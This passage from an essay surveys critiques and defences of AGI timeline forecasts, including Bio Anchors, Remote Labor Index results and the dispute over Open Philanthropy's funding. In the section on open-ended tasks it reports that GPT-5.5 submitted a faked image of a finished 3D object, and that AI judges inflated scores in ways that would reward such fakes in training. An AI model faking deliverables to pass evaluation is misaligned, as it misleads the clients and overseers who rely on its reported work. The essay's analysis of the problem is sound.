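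The weak point of this calculation is the $20 trillion figure, which depends on AI costing about as much as the workers it replaced. If competition drove prices far below wages, AI could do all remote work and bring in much less revenue. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that Nvidia's sales measure what companies spend on AI, which may be much more than the value they get from it.

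Erdil expected high prices because of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to optimise animals for seeing and moving, but almost none to optimise them for arithmetic. Computers are therefore billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by Erdil's estimate only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research on the web. He expected AI's advantage in speed and cost to keep shrinking as it moves on to work that involves looking at things, using tools and keeping track of a long project.

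In that case, AI that did all remote work might need as much computation as the brains of the people who do it now. Erdil put a brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the end of 2024, all the Nvidia chips in the world's data centres could together do about 4 × 10²¹, the equivalent of four million brains. If chips kept getting cheaper at the current rate for 20 years and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, the total would reach about 10²⁶, or ten times the computing power of all human brains. This was his other way of arriving at a date around 2045.

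*Humanity's First Exam* is nearly a direct test of the paradox. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, all of which at least one model got wrong while the team was writing them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

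To measure consistency, the researchers ran each question six times and calculated the chance that a model would get all four variants right four times in a row. If it answers variant *j* correctly in *c*ⱼ of the six runs, its score for the group is

C(*c*₁,4)/C(6,4) × C(*c*₂,4)/C(6,4) × C(*c*₃,4)/C(6,4) × C(*c*₄,4)/C(6,4)

where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four runs out of *n*. This is a harsh measure. A model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 scores 5/15, or one third, for that group. On average the five best models scored 85.8%.

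People would probably have scored lower on the exam. Working with pen and paper, individual testers got 90.8% of the final questions right, even though the researchers had thrown out any question that more than one of four testers failed. Someone with a 90.8% chance on each of four variants would get all four right only 68% of the time, even without having to repeat any. The exam shows that the best models still make silly mistakes, but it doesn't show that they make more than people do.

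The pattern of mistakes is better evidence for Erdil's view. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, far more than the share of questions that were purely visual. Models did best on mathematics and worst on vision, while the human testers did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more thinking time raised its consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

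Other tests show the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts at visual puzzles to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six models scored 10.6% on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) used a broader set of visual questions, and eight models all failed 16% of them in every run. GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the comparison later, answered at least some of those correctly.

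Erdil was therefore right about which abilities would lag, but he seems to have been wrong about how long. On the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, consistency rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 31% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The Remote Labor Index is directly relevant to Erdil's forecast because it consists of remote work, much of it visual. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the odds that the best agent would complete a project rose from about 0.026 to 0.70, a factor of 27. Another year at that rate would raise them to about 19, a success rate of 95%. This extrapolates from only one benchmark, and the last projects may be much harder than the first. But Erdil gives a 70% chance that remote work won't be fully automated before 2035, and that figure is now reasonable only if progress slows soon and severely.

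The index's limited coverage still favours him. It leaves out projects that require the freelancer to talk to someone, work whose results take time to judge, and most of the categories on Upwork. A 95% score would therefore leave a lot of remote work to do, and the omitted work may be harder. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organisation, including graphic design and planning research, in which the model has to find out for itself what matters. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. In a colleague's earlier attempt, AI had failed every task. The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

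Erdil's median of 20 years now looks too long. His explanation of why the last stretch will be slow is more convincing, and it is a good reason for forecasters to keep some probability on dates well after 2035. Separately, he doubted that AI could speed up its own development much without more chips.

### Postponed dates and the investment bubble

Yarrow Bouchard, another regular critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes much further than Fodor or Erdil. In 2025 Bouchard predicted that AGI would not exist on 1 January 2030 and would still not be close. Later that year, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

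The main argument that effective altruists expect AI to advance too fast is that current AI learns inefficiently. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to learn new skills quickly from little experience, so a system that learns slowly from huge amounts of data lacks it, however many skills it has. Building larger models would give AI more skills without making it learn more efficiently.

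But AGI, if it means AI that can do most valuable work, may not need to learn the way people do. A model trained on enough accounts could replace an accountant without learning as fast as a trainee. The objection is stronger for the parts of a job that no training data covers, such as what a particular client dislikes or how a particular firm keeps its records. The Remote Labor Index can't settle this, because each project comes with all the files the work requires. Epoch's tasks are a better test, and the models failed to match an employee on them, which gives Bouchard some support.

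None of this justifies odds of 1,000 to 1. To give those odds, Bouchard would have to be almost certain that nobody will find a more efficient way to train models within seven years, and that no amount of inefficient training could make up for the lack of one. Bouchard also cites a calculation by Toby Ord, another of the movement's founders, that reinforcement learning would need a million times as much computing power to produce an improvement as big as the step from one GPT generation to the next. A year later, no company had a million times as much computing power, but the best agents had gone from completing almost none of the freelance projects to completing two in five, so the companies evidently found other ways to improve them.

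In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (December 2025), Bouchard compared AI forecasters to Elon Musk, who for about seven years had predicted that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within a year or so, and moved the date each year. The date in *AI 2027* had slipped to 2028 and then 2029, and the Metaculus forecast had moved from 2030 to 2033 in less than a year. Bouchard calculated in a footnote that if the forecast kept slipping by three years per year, it would be 2057 by the time 2033 arrived, but admitted in a later footnote that this extrapolation was ridiculous.

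The forecasters did change their minds in 2025, but Musk's predictions look bad because they always moved in the same direction. The AI forecasts moved earlier for several years, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. That is roughly what one would expect from people who respond to news, although the forecasters may still respond too much.

Bouchard's remaining argument is that the same optimism drives both the forecasts and investment in AI. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, which Bouchard thinks earns no profit and can do little of practical value for businesses. A crash, Bouchard argues, "would be a strong signal that this optimism has been misplaced".

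In the comments under the post, however, Bouchard argued that investors aren't betting on AGI. The analysts whose reports Bouchard had read expected better spreadsheets, online shopping and customer service. If that is what investors are paying for, a crash would show that they had overpaid for such software, which has much less to do with AGI. Bouchard replied that the evidence is asymmetric, because a computer's inability to play chess would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but Deep Blue's success in 1996 was hardly evidence for it.

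Evidence can be lopsided in this way, but only up to a point. The probability someone gives AGI today has to equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after a crash and after no crash, weighted by how likely each is. So the more confidently someone expects a crash, the less a crash can lower the probability they give AGI. If Bouchard thinks a crash is 90% likely, and a crash would lower the probability of AGI by one percentage point, then the absence of a crash has to raise it by nine, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9.

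It's also hard to say when the prediction would have failed. Bouchard suggested that the bubble might burst in six months or in three years, and added that nobody could know. It had not burst by early December 2026. A crash could delay AGI by cutting off the money for chips. But the internet companies of the 1990s were a bubble too, and the people who expected the internet to change the economy were right.

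Bouchard also cites a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A commenter replied that "unlikely" can easily mean a chance above 10%, which would be enough to justify what effective altruists spend on AI safety. Others disagreed, arguing that the money could have gone to nuclear disarmament and that some proposals for controlling AI might do harm. Even if the reply is correct, it justifies the spending but doesn't show whether the forecast dates for AGI are too early.

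### Multiplying the steps to AGI

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. They meant AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, for no more than it costs to hire people. They listed ten things that would have to happen, estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

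| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
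| Problems caused by AI do not delay it too long | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Most of the individual estimates look moderate, which makes the total of 0.4% striking. The total is also very sensitive to them. Halving the chance of failure at every step, so that 60% becomes 80% and 40% becomes 70%, raises it to 12%. A forecaster who was a little too pessimistic at each step would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of 30.

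Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The simplest version of their complaint is that the steps are correlated. If five steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, all five succeed about 3% of the time. But the steps could all depend on whether AI research goes well in general, with each having a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If both cases are equally likely, each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance that all five succeed is about 30% (half of 0.9⁵, plus a negligible amount), more than nine times as high.

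Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem, and their method allows for it. In the imaginary example, someone who had seen the first step succeed should raise the chance of the second from 50% to 82%, and multiplying such conditional chances gives the right answer. Their own figures are conditional in this way. They said they would have put the chance of the growth in chip production far below 46% if they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded.

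So the dispute is about whether they raised the later figures enough, and it's doubtful that they did. By the fourth row of the table, the world has AI that can do nearly any human task, learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour. Companies would have overwhelming reasons to build robots and chip factories, and millions of cheap, capable AI engineers to help. A 60% chance of good robots, followed by a 46% chance of enough chips, seems low for such a world. People find it hard to fully imagine that several things they thought unlikely have already happened.

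Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in an exchange with Sanders, arguing that several of the steps can make up for each other. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and smarter AI can work with clumsier robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2, because a high value of one can make up for a low value of another. He also argued that the list neglects the possibility that AI that is poor at physical work could still automate research and development, which could then solve the remaining problems.

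Sanders replied that Christiano had misread several of the steps, and he thought their main disagreement was over how much AI would accelerate its own improvement. He expected acceleration, but thought even very capable AI researchers would need time and computing power for their experiments.

The commenters also disagreed about the last five steps, which together cut the total by 62%. One argued that if the first five steps happen by 2043, they will probably happen only just before then, leaving little time for a war to derail anything. The two forecasters drew the opposite conclusion, that if AGI would otherwise arrive just in time, even a short delay would push it past the deadline. Who is right depends on whether the first five estimates already include the effects of wars and recessions, which the list doesn't make clear. The disagreement matters little, though, because removing all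 five steps would raise the total to only 1.1%.

The third step matters most, and the Remote Labor Index offers a rough check on it. Fable 5 could spend at most $150 per project, and it succeeded on 16.1% of the projects, which took people an average of 28.9 hours each. If its successes were of average length, acceptable work that would take a person an hour cost at most 150/(0.161 × 28.9), or about $32, including spending on failures. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, the figure would be under $13. These prices apply only to work that AI can already do, while the step requires a similar price for nearly all work. Still, a 16% chance of getting below $25 an hour by 2043 now looks much too low.

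Raising that step to 80% brings the total to 2%, and also raising the steps for robots and chips to 90% brings it to nearly 6%. That is fifteen times the original estimate but still far below what most effective altruists would say, because the first two steps and the five possible disasters still reduce it a lot. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute those estimates too, or accept Christiano's view that the list is the wrong way to approach the question.

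The estimate also conflicts with effective altruists' forecasts less than it appears to. In later comments, Sanders, who works at OpenAI, agreed that AGI by 2043 was "much, much" more likely than transformative AGI by then. He and Allyn-Feuer had put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, and he guessed 3% for 2053. The AI Futures Project's definition of AGI requires neither robots nor low prices, so its dates and Sanders's could both be right. The forecast from attendees of the Summit on Existential Security does conflict with his. Their median date of 2033 was for AI that could do over 90% of jobs better and more cheaply than people, which is close to what he thought had a 0.4% chance of existing by 2043.

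### Fast capabilities, slow organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but doubt that society will change at the same speed. AI might soon discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want researchers to study how to speed up such steps, which people who expect superintelligence to remove all obstacles tend to ignore.

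Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the basis for this view the year before in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their examples of "normal" technologies were important ones, electricity and the internet, and they expected AI to change work slowly, as those had.

This claim is about the effects of AI, and it could be correct even if AGI arrived next year. It counts against the inference that most workers will lose their jobs soon after AGI arrives, but not against effective altruists' forecasts, most of which are about when AI will reach certain capabilities.

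*Humanity's First Exam* gives firms a sensible reason to adopt AI slowly. When one of the twelve best models failed on a group of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A manager who tested only those three would conclude that the model could do the task. Asking again wouldn't always help either. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of answers right on one try and 97.9% when it needs only one success in four tries, so it repeats nearly all its mistakes on every try. A firm that depends on such a model needs people or procedures to catch these mistakes, and setting those up takes time.

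Slow adoption is less reassuring about the scenario that most worries the AI Futures Project, because AI companies can use their own models for research as soon as they have trained them, without waiting for regulators, customers or clinical trials. Some dangers also need very few users. A criminal group that wants to break into computer networks won't wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

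Kapoor and colleagues' one claim about capabilities bears directly on the forecast dates. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check, such as code that has to pass tests, and open-ended tasks, where success is a matter of judgment. Most evaluations of AI's ability to do AI research use checkable tasks. When their group had frontier agents do open-ended research and write it up as papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers without hesitation.

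The freelance projects suggest that the chasm is narrower than that. People had to judge every project, because no program can check whether a client would accept an architectural drawing or an animation, yet AI still improved very quickly. But freelancers are told what the client wants, while researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, so Kapoor and colleagues may still be right about research.

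There is also some evidence that AI companies will find it harder to train models for open-ended work. They can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried using AI to mark the freelance projects, the AI judges gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human evaluators did, and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of the finished object, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry. A company that used such a judge in training would reward its models for producing convincing fakes.

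The same report adds that, unlike in programming, projects that take people longer were not reliably harder for AI. This is a problem for forecasts that date AGI by extending METR's time horizon, because they assume that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty.

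## The case that their forecasts were too slow, and the defence of them

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks effective altruists' forecasts put AGI too far away. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI. In December 2025 he published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which accused Open Philanthropy, and Oxford effective altruists such as MacAskill, of badly misjudging AI in the years before ChatGPT. He wrote that they thought AGI was about 30 years away and put the chance that it would ruin humanity below 10%. In his view, these beliefs determined how the movement spent its money, and Open Philanthropy promoted them at the expense of better ones.

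Yudkowsky invited insiders to prove him wrong by showing that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people who expected AGI sooner had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind earlier dates. He would not accept as proof that staff had discussed such dates, or that Karnofsky had publicly given at least a 10% chance by 2036. He compared that estimate to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, while someone else tries to get people into the lifeboats.

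Yudkowsky has a stake in the matter, because MIRI wanted funding from Open Philanthropy. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Cotra's report, Bio Anchors, represented the views that would determine MIRI's chances of getting it. The report is also his main evidence.

### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra looked for the year in which a developer could first afford the compute needed to train transformative AI.

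Nobody knew how much compute was necessary, so she estimated it using six comparisons with biology, called "anchors". Three of them assume a neural network about as powerful as a human brain and differ in their "horizon", roughly how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A network that learns from year-long projects needs far more compute for each piece of feedback than one that learns from tasks lasting a few seconds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post lists her central estimates of the compute needed with 2020 methods.

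| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Compute required (FLOP) | Date at 2.5-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 2033 |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from tasks of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 2040 |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 2046 |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that learns from tasks of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 |
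| Long horizon | A brain-like network that learns from tasks of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 2058 |
| Evolution | What all animal brains computed over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2065 |

The dates in the last column come from a simplified calculation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the wait is

years = log₁₀(compute required / 10²³) / log₁₀(*g*)

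With *g* = 2.5, the rate in Davidson's 2023 model, the medium-horizon anchor takes 29 years.

Cotra's own calculation was more detailed. She expected chips to get cheaper and developers to spend more, reaching $1 billion for a single training run in 2025. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a total reduction of 100 to 100,000 times. She weighted the anchors to get a probability distribution for the compute required, then used it to calculate the chance that developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI by a given year. That chance reached 50% around 2050.

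When Cotra shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, she called the numbers "very much in flux". She asked readers not to circulate the key charts because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### Why it missed

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and attributes the error mainly to one number. His evidence is John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared the assumptions of Davidson's model with data Epoch AI had collected since.

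Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on how quickly spending would rise and chips would get cheaper. The $1 billion training run was a bold forecast in 2020, and Epoch later put the cost of training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, at about $400 million. Both forecasters ignored the possibility that companies would train models for longer, but their larger error was about algorithms. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was nearer 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, compared with 243 times at 200%.

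By his account, the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Getting from GPT-3 to AGI meant increasing effective compute by a factor of about 10¹². That takes 12/log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years at the slower rate and 12/log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11.7 years at the faster one. Counted from 2020, those put AGI at about 2042 and 2032.

The first date is suspicious, because Cotra's median was about 2050. The 3.6 looks like a slip, since Alexander gives the same number for Epoch's measurement of growth in physical compute alone. Crox's own figures are about 2.5-fold a year for Davidson's original model and about 12-fold in Epoch's data. At those rates, twelve orders of magnitude take 30.2 years and 11.1 years respectively, and the slower rate leads to 2050, in line with Cotra's median. So the mistake about growth was larger than Alexander's figures suggest.

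The 30% figure goes back to a single study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much compute each of six well-known image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

Cotra then lowered the rate, because researchers had worked directly on image recognition with a clear score to aim at, while nobody could practise on transformative AI, which didn't exist. It might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her halving times of two to three and a half years correspond to gains of 22% to 41% a year. She warned that some readers would adjust the study's figure in the opposite direction, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any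 other main part of the model.

The study's own figure was also too low, because the study measured progress towards AlexNet's performance, which had become an easy target. Computer chess shows how much the choice of target matters. In a discussion under one of Yudkowsky's earlier essays, Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of much more than 1,000. On this measure, which resembles Hernandez and Brown's, software looks much less important than hardware. If the target is instead the standard of play of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old program could hardly reach that standard on any computer.

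Later research supports this explanation. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Innovations that help equally at every scale made training less than ten times as efficient overall and account for under 10% of the total gain. A study that holds performance at the level of a small 2012 model will miss most of the gains from innovations that depend on scale.

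A different method also supports the higher rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares training compute with METR's time horizon within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year.

The next table corrects the growth rate one step at a time, for the same twelve orders of magnitude.

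| Assumption | Annual growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original rates | 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| The image study's rate, without Cotra's adjustment | 3.2-fold | 24 | 2044 |
| Epoch's rate of algorithmic progress | 5.8-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| Epoch's growth in physical compute as well | 12-fold | 11 | 2031 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for 14 of the 19 years, and about six of those 14 come from Cotra's adjustment. Even if she had used the only study of this kind without adjusting it, her forecast would still have been too late. The other five years come from physical compute, which grew four- to five-fold a year in Epoch's data but only about two-fold in Davidson's model. Alexander is therefore a little generous about the other inputs, at least Davidson's.

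He is also too generous when he reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. Faster growth alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the compute required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000, because he judged that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He acknowledged that this change was more debatable than the first. So about half of the correction came from changing the estimate of how much compute AGI needs, which the comparisons with biology were meant to provide.

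### Whether the method was sound

Yudkowsky had attacked those comparisons in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected someone to find a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant. He noted that for decades people had been predicting that AI was about 30 years away, and argued that a model with so many adjustable numbers could easily produce the date its readers found respectable. He would not give his own date, but said that if he had to name the direction of Cotra's error, her date was too late.

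Karnofsky responded three weeks later in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He objected that most of the critique concerned assumptions Cotra had not made about how developers would build transformative AI. He also called her method the biggest influence on his own forecast dates, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. That supports Yudkowsky's belief that the report mattered to the people in charge.

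Carl Shulman, a researcher and longtime adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave the best defence of the approach in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Over the history of AI, the available compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so it makes sense for a forecaster who predicts progress from its causes to start with compute. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that a steady number of researchers can still produce much better algorithms. She suggested that no amount of compute would turn ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, into GPT-3. The record since then supports Shulman's view that compute is important, but Cotra's largest error was about algorithms.

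A later criticism concerns Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based it partly on how other inventions compare with nature, such as solar panels with leaves and dialysis machines with kidneys. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020. They would give much the same answer for 2000 or 2040, even though the algorithms of those years were or will be very different.

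Alexander replies that doubts about the anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and a forecaster who keeps only the medium-horizon anchor gets nearly the same date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) compares this to an economist who reaches a sensible growth forecast by averaging one that assumes the return of Christ with one that assumes a visit from generous aliens, which would not make anyone trust the economist's other estimates.

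The choice of anchor matters less when growth is faster. The dates in the first table run from 2033 to 2065 at 2.5-fold growth, but the same anchors give dates from 2025 to 2037 at 12-fold growth. At the faster rate, a poor choice of anchor shifts the forecast by a few years instead of a few decades. This makes the method more useful than Yudkowsky allowed, although for a reason Cotra didn't know about in 2020.

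The closest thing to the new method Yudkowsky expected is test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* treats this as exactly the kind of change he meant. Earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last. GPT-5 probably used little more than twice as much as GPT-4, yet AI kept improving quickly. Alexander sees test-time compute as a change in the trend, but one too small to explain an error of this size. A commenter adds that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Alexander still credits one part of Yudkowsky's argument, that either deep learning would succeed before 2050 or researchers would look for something better and probably find it.

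Kokotajlo's experience is the best evidence that the framework could have worked. He called Bio Anchors the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared it to a climate model. He then changed the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he found more realistic, and got a median of around 2030. He recalled this in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, and Yudkowsky asked why anyone should use a model that can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, since its users must be choosing the inputs to suit their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed they still played a central part.

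Both of them have a point. Nobody could learn the rate of algorithmic progress from the spreadsheet, but they could see from it that the answer depended heavily on that rate. Cotra would have done better to give an explicit range for it, as Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022. He also guessed then that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. Cotra had entered the most uncertain rates as single values, so her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect.

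It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky forecast any better, because he avoided giving dates. One commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from an even-odds bet he made in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and from his remark in December 2022 that a child conceived then might not live to start kindergarten. The commenter thought Yudkowsky would prove more accurate than Cotra if AI could destroy humanity and run the economy alone before 2037, and less accurate otherwise, and put the chances at about even. Yudkowsky answered that it is better to admit ignorance than to publish wrong numbers. That is reasonable advice, but someone who follows it can't also claim to have made the more accurate forecast.

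### Whether the 30-year figure governed funding

Several people with inside knowledge replied to Yudkowsky in December 2025. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that if one had to attribute a single view to Open Philanthropy in 2020, it would be a median of about 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin, though he said this leaves out a lot of disagreement among its staff. But he doubted that the figure much affected grants for technical research, because people nearly always prefer to prepare for earlier dates, when they have a better chance of influencing the outcome.

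Suppose, for example, that a funder in 2020 gives transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, as Cotra did, and thinks a dollar spent now does ten times as much good if the technology arrives by then as if it arrives later. If a dollar does 1 unit of good in the later case, the early case contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units of expected good per dollar, and the later case contributes 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The funder should mostly prepare for the early case while thinking it unlikely. The conclusion would be the same if the chance were 50%.

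Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks Open Philanthropy did behave like this. He believes most of its AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier dates and greater danger than its average forecast implied. He says a funder that had planned only for AI more than 30 years away would have made very different grants. He cites Karnofsky's 2016 statement that AI would have been a lower priority for the organisation if he had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years below 10%. Karnofsky writes that between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

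The example also shows a weakness in this defence. When the chance of early arrival rises from 15% to 50%, the expected good from a dollar spent on AI rises from 2.35 units to 5.5. The funder would still choose the same kind of project, but would have reason to spend more on it and less on global health or farm animals. So the 30-year figure could have reduced total spending on AI even if no individual grant depended on it. None of the replies gives a breakdown of grants that would settle this, and Shlegeris acknowledges giving evidence for only some of his claims.

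Karnofsky doubts that more spending would have been better. People with the shortest timelines wanted Open Philanthropy to put more money into technical research and less into policy, and some of them treated the amount it gave away as a measure of success. He thinks following their advice would often have done harm, even if AGI was close. Yudkowsky objects to what the organisation did fund. He thinks a funder that tells researchers AGI is probably far off, and pays them to write about it just in case, gets papers that make matters worse. Shlegeris thinks this is a poor description of the staff he knew.

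The insiders' other answer is Davidson's model, which adds the feedback from automated research that Cotra left out. In his report, on Coefficient Giving's website, AI speeds up progress in both software and chips. Alexander estimates that this moves the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

Shah thinks Bio Anchors' forecast was too late mainly because it left out AI speeding up its own development. That omission can't explain the errors of 2020 to 2025, when people were still doing nearly all the research. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that the speedup had barely begun. The omission may explain more of the error from now on, given METR's recent estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up.

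Davidson published his *Takeoff speeds report* in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. An engineer who worked on it says the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features and answering reviewers, and had nearly finished before ChatGPT's release. He thanks Yudkowsky for feedback in the acknowledgements. This timeline rebuts the suspicion that Open Philanthropy waited until early dates were respectable, but not Yudkowsky's complaint, because Open Philanthropy had still not promoted the earlier date before ChatGPT.

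Cotra, however, published her revised median of 2040, only 18 years away, in August 2022. Yudkowsky's conditions exclude posts by individual employees, but her 2020 report, which he relies on heavily, was also the work of one employee and was shared as a draft. Another commenter points to a 2017 report that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute helped produce for Finland's foreign ministry, which mentions a 50% chance of AGI before 2040. These examples show that the movement was publishing dates less than 30 years away before ChatGPT, but not that people with early dates controlled money.

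So Yudkowsky is right about what Open Philanthropy's leaders believed, since Karnofsky's own median in 2021 was even later than Cotra's. Yudkowsky's claim that this belief controlled funding is much weaker, because the 2016 statement shows that the possibility of early AI was already a reason for the grants. A better forecast might still have led to larger grants.

### How much exact dates matter

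Some critics think the community spends too much effort on dates. Shah argues that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, that researchers need to know little more than that it could be soon, and that debating the year wastes time and divides people. Yudkowsky complains that people trade timelines like astrological signs. Karnofsky distinguishes good predictions from good decisions. A trader can decide whether to buy a share, and how to limit the risk, without working out the probability of every future price. Karnofsky's own dates have changed a great deal, and he now gives transformative AI more than a 50% chance by about 2031, but he thinks a 10% chance by 2036 was already enough to justify urgent work.

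Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, thinks the focus on dates is harmful. She has seen people abandon projects that would have had their full effect in 2029 and spend months looking for faster, usually worse ones. They treat the median forecast date as a deadline, even though half the probability lies beyond it and a project can do good before it is complete. She advises choosing work that makes sense across a wide range of dates. One reader replied that better forecasts would still improve many decisions, and that evidence-based forecasts have persuaded people in government to take AI seriously.

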